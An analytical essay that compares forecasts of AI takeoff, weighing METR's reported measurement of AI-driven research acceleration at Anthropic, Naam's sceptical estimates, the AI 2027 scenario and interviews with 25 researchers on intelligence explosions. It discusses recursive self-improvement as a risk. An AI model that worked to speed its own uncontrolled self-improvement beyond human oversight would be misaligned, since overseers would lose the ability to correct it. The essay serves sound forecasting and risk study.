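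Suppose that each doubling of algorithmic efficiency adds five points to the index and makes the next doubling twice as hard to find. These numbers are invented, but they give the same threshold. At 15% a point, five points make research about twice as productive (1.15⁵ ≈ 2.01), which offsets the extra difficulty. At 9% a point, five points make research only 1.54 times as productive, so each doubling takes about 30% longer than the last.

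The conclusion depends heavily on how much capability each doubling of efficiency adds. If a doubling adds ten points instead of five, a return of 9% a point makes research 2.4 times as productive, and the loop easily sustains itself. The return is also uncertain, because it comes from engineers' reports of their own productivity. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation back-of-the-envelope and stress that the return has not been constant.

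Their result is compatible with METR's. Anthropic's computing power and staff were growing throughout the period, while the definition from Cunningham, who works at METR, holds such inputs fixed. AI can therefore double the pace of research at a company that keeps buying chips, even if progress would slow down once the company stopped buying them.

Cunningham and colleagues also ask AI companies to publish the numbers that would improve the estimate most: how fast algorithms improve inside the company, how it divides its research spending among people, data and computing, and what share of technical advances AI produces. METR saw information on algorithmic efficiency, training compute and who had contributed to progress, but redactions removed much of the detail. People with the full information can therefore already make a better estimate than the paper's, but the public can't.

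*Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) is much more sceptical. Naam argued from computational complexity in 2014, but now argues from data. He estimates that the loop of AI improving AI would need to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress much faster than nearly any other technology, but thinks that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that companies may need better AI just to stop progress from slowing.

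Naam's chart of the loop's strength cites the model by Cunningham and colleagues, whose figures put the loop at about 60% of the required strength. Naam puts it at 10–20%, if his shortfall applies to the same quantity. In the example with five points per doubling, each point would then make research about 1.4–2.8% more productive, compared with 9% using Cunningham and colleagues' figures. They disagree widely even though they use similar equations and can see mostly the same public evidence.

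One objection to Naam's case is that he wrote before METR published its findings. He saw no sign of a runaway acceleration in the available data, but the acceleration at Anthropic is clearest in models that the company had not released. Fitting a curve to public models may therefore miss the latest part of the trend. Fitting a constant return is also a problem, because AI was changing over this period from a tool that suggested lines of code into one that could run experiments. If the return rose towards the end of the period, an average over the whole period will understate the return at the end.

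These objections weaken Naam's estimate, but they don't show that the loop is strong enough. A doubling of pace at a company with growing resources still fits his view. Naam says that he could be wrong, that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI progress, and that better data are needed.

### Research without an answer key

Most of these measurements use tasks whose results a computer can check. METR warns that the AECI's focus on such tasks may exaggerate the acceleration, and it is less sure how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at broad, loosely defined work. In an earlier METR test, software project maintainers reviewed AI-written code that had passed a standard benchmark's automated tests, and they would have rejected about half of it.

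Research also involves deciding what is worth testing and what the results mean, and a computer can't easily check those judgments. Anthropic's staff told METR that AI speeds up research mostly by assisting people. METR also saw some signs that AI's fully autonomous contributions would soon matter more.

A takeoff forecast depends mainly on whether this kind of judgement improves along with the scores. If it does, a company could go from using AI assistants to using AI researchers fairly quickly. Otherwise, the index could keep rising twice as fast as before while people still chose every research direction, and their attention would limit the pace of research.

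### *AI 2027* against events

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, is the most detailed takeoff forecast we can compare with events. It estimates how long people alone would need to get from one stage of AI to the next, then shortens each period according to how much AI would speed up the research. It assumes that algorithmic progress would be five times as fast with an AI able to replace a company's best programmers, 25 times as fast with one able to replace its best researchers, and 250 times as fast with one far better than those researchers. In the scenario, the first of these AIs arrives in March 2027, and superintelligence follows within about a year.

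The forecasters later graded their predictions for 2025 and found that the quantities they could measure had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that slower pace, the AI programmer would arrive about a year late, in early 2028.

Events in 2026 look closer to the *AI 2027* scenario, at least at Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks METR's finding puts AI several months ahead of the scenario. Naam compares the scenario with measures of real-world research and sees little resemblance. All three assessments may be defensible because they cover different years and quantities.

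Even the speed-up figures need converting before we can compare them. *AI 2027* gives the speed-up in algorithmic progress alone. In its scenario, AI makes the leading company's algorithms improve 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. METR's figure of 1.9 is for the growth of overall capability, part of which comes from training on more chips. If half of the earlier progress came from chips and that half has continued at the same rate, software must now be improving 2.8 times as fast as before to bring the total to 1.9. If AI caused 80% of that acceleration, AI alone would make software improve about 2.4 times as fast.

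That would put Anthropic roughly on the scenario's schedule in October 2026, or slightly ahead. The comparison assumes that the half-and-half split is right and that a point on Anthropic's index means the same thing before and after the acceleration. It also uses METR's central estimate, and with the 1.4 that METR obtained from all developers' models, software would be improving only 1.8 times as fast.

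None of these measurements test *AI 2027*'s forecast of a hard takeoff. Nobody has observed an AI that speeds up research 25-fold, let alone 250-fold. *AI 2027* bases those figures on its authors' judgement about systems whose designs they didn't know. Even if the forecast is right about the period before a takeoff, it could be wrong about the takeoff itself.

### What 25 researchers expected

People who build AI systems might know something that the published measurements leave out. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the others came from elsewhere in industry or from non-profits.

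The researchers largely agreed about the early stages. Seventeen described a path on which AI first helps people to program, then handles parts of the research by itself, and finally runs whole research projects. They accepted that recursive improvement could follow but disagreed about when it would happen and how fast it would go. Researchers at universities were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies.

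This divide has at least two possible explanations. Researchers at the companies see unreleased systems, so they may have better evidence. They also chose to work at companies that expect AI to become enormously powerful, and may have believed in explosive growth before they joined. The interviews don't provide enough evidence to separate these explanations. METR became more confident of an acceleration after looking at Anthropic's internal data, which gives some support to the first.

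Not everyone with inside knowledge seems to have a clear view of what comes next, though. One scientist at a leading company compared the moment when AI starts improving itself rapidly to an "event horizon", because they couldn't see what lay beyond it. Twenty of the 25 still considered automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. People can believe a process is dangerous without being able to predict its speed, and that uncertainty may be part of why they are concerned.

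The sample doesn't represent AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven agreed to take part. They found ten of the 25 participants through recommendations and professional connections, some of them in AI safety. They told participants that an intelligence explosion meant exponential growth that no longer needs human help, which is a lower bar than growth whose rate keeps rising. Under this definition, someone who expected AI to improve by a steady 50% a year without people would count as expecting an explosion.

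Seventeen participants expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the most capable research systems for their own use, which would make takeoff speed harder to measure from outside. The practice had begun by the time METR visited Anthropic. Anyone relying on released models in October 2026 would have been several months behind.

### Whether the forecasts have converged

Estimates of how much AI currently speeds up research have moved closer together. The system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave a factor of at least 1.5, the one for Haiku 5.5 gave 1.7, and METR gave about 2. These estimates aren't independent, because they all depend on Anthropic's data. But they rule out some views people held quite recently, such as that AI was making no real difference to the pace of research, or that it was already making Anthropic's progress ten times as fast.

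There is less agreement on which benchmarks to watch. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, suspects that progress in advanced mathematics affects Epoch's index more, while Anthropic's includes more programming and other multi-step agent tasks. He gives more weight to Anthropic's because those skills matter more for starting a feedback loop. That is a good reason to use Anthropic's index to study research speed, but the same emphasis makes it a worse guide to how fast AI is improving at everything else.

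Forecasts of what happens next still differ widely. Mowshowitz thinks a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Todd extends Anthropic's index of AI-led research and gets nearly full automation by the end of 2027. In February 2026 Kwa published a simple model that predicted 99% automation of AI research in about 2032. Naam doubts that even full automation would cause an explosion. The forecasts differ partly because they were made at different times, and Kwa might well give an earlier year today. But METR's staff all had access to the same internal evidence in the same months and still disagreed about how to interpret it.

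Measurements of existing AI systems can't determine how long a takeoff would last, because they show only how much those systems speed up research, and the length of a takeoff depends on how that speedup changes with their successors. Suppose research now goes twice as fast as it used to and that, if the pace rises any further, the next doubling takes two years' worth of progress at the old rate. The table shows how much further progress would follow, in years at the old rate, under three assumptions about later doublings.

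| What happens to the pace | Progress after 1 year | Progress after 2 years |
|---|---|---|
| It stays at 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last | 3.4 | 12.8 |
| Each doubling needs the same amount of progress | 3.4 | No limit, after about 17 months |

The last two cases are almost impossible to tell apart after a year. Five months later, one has grown to infinity in the model and the other is still finite. Real progress would hit some limit before then, but the two cases could still lead to very different takeoffs.

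METR's data describe the models that Anthropic had trained by October 2026. Researchers can use the data to check whether each model helped more than the one before it, which nobody could measure in 2011. A forecaster who extends that series assumes that the next few designs will resemble the last few. That assumption is reasonable for a year of larger models and better training, but poor if the AI finds a different way to build its successor.
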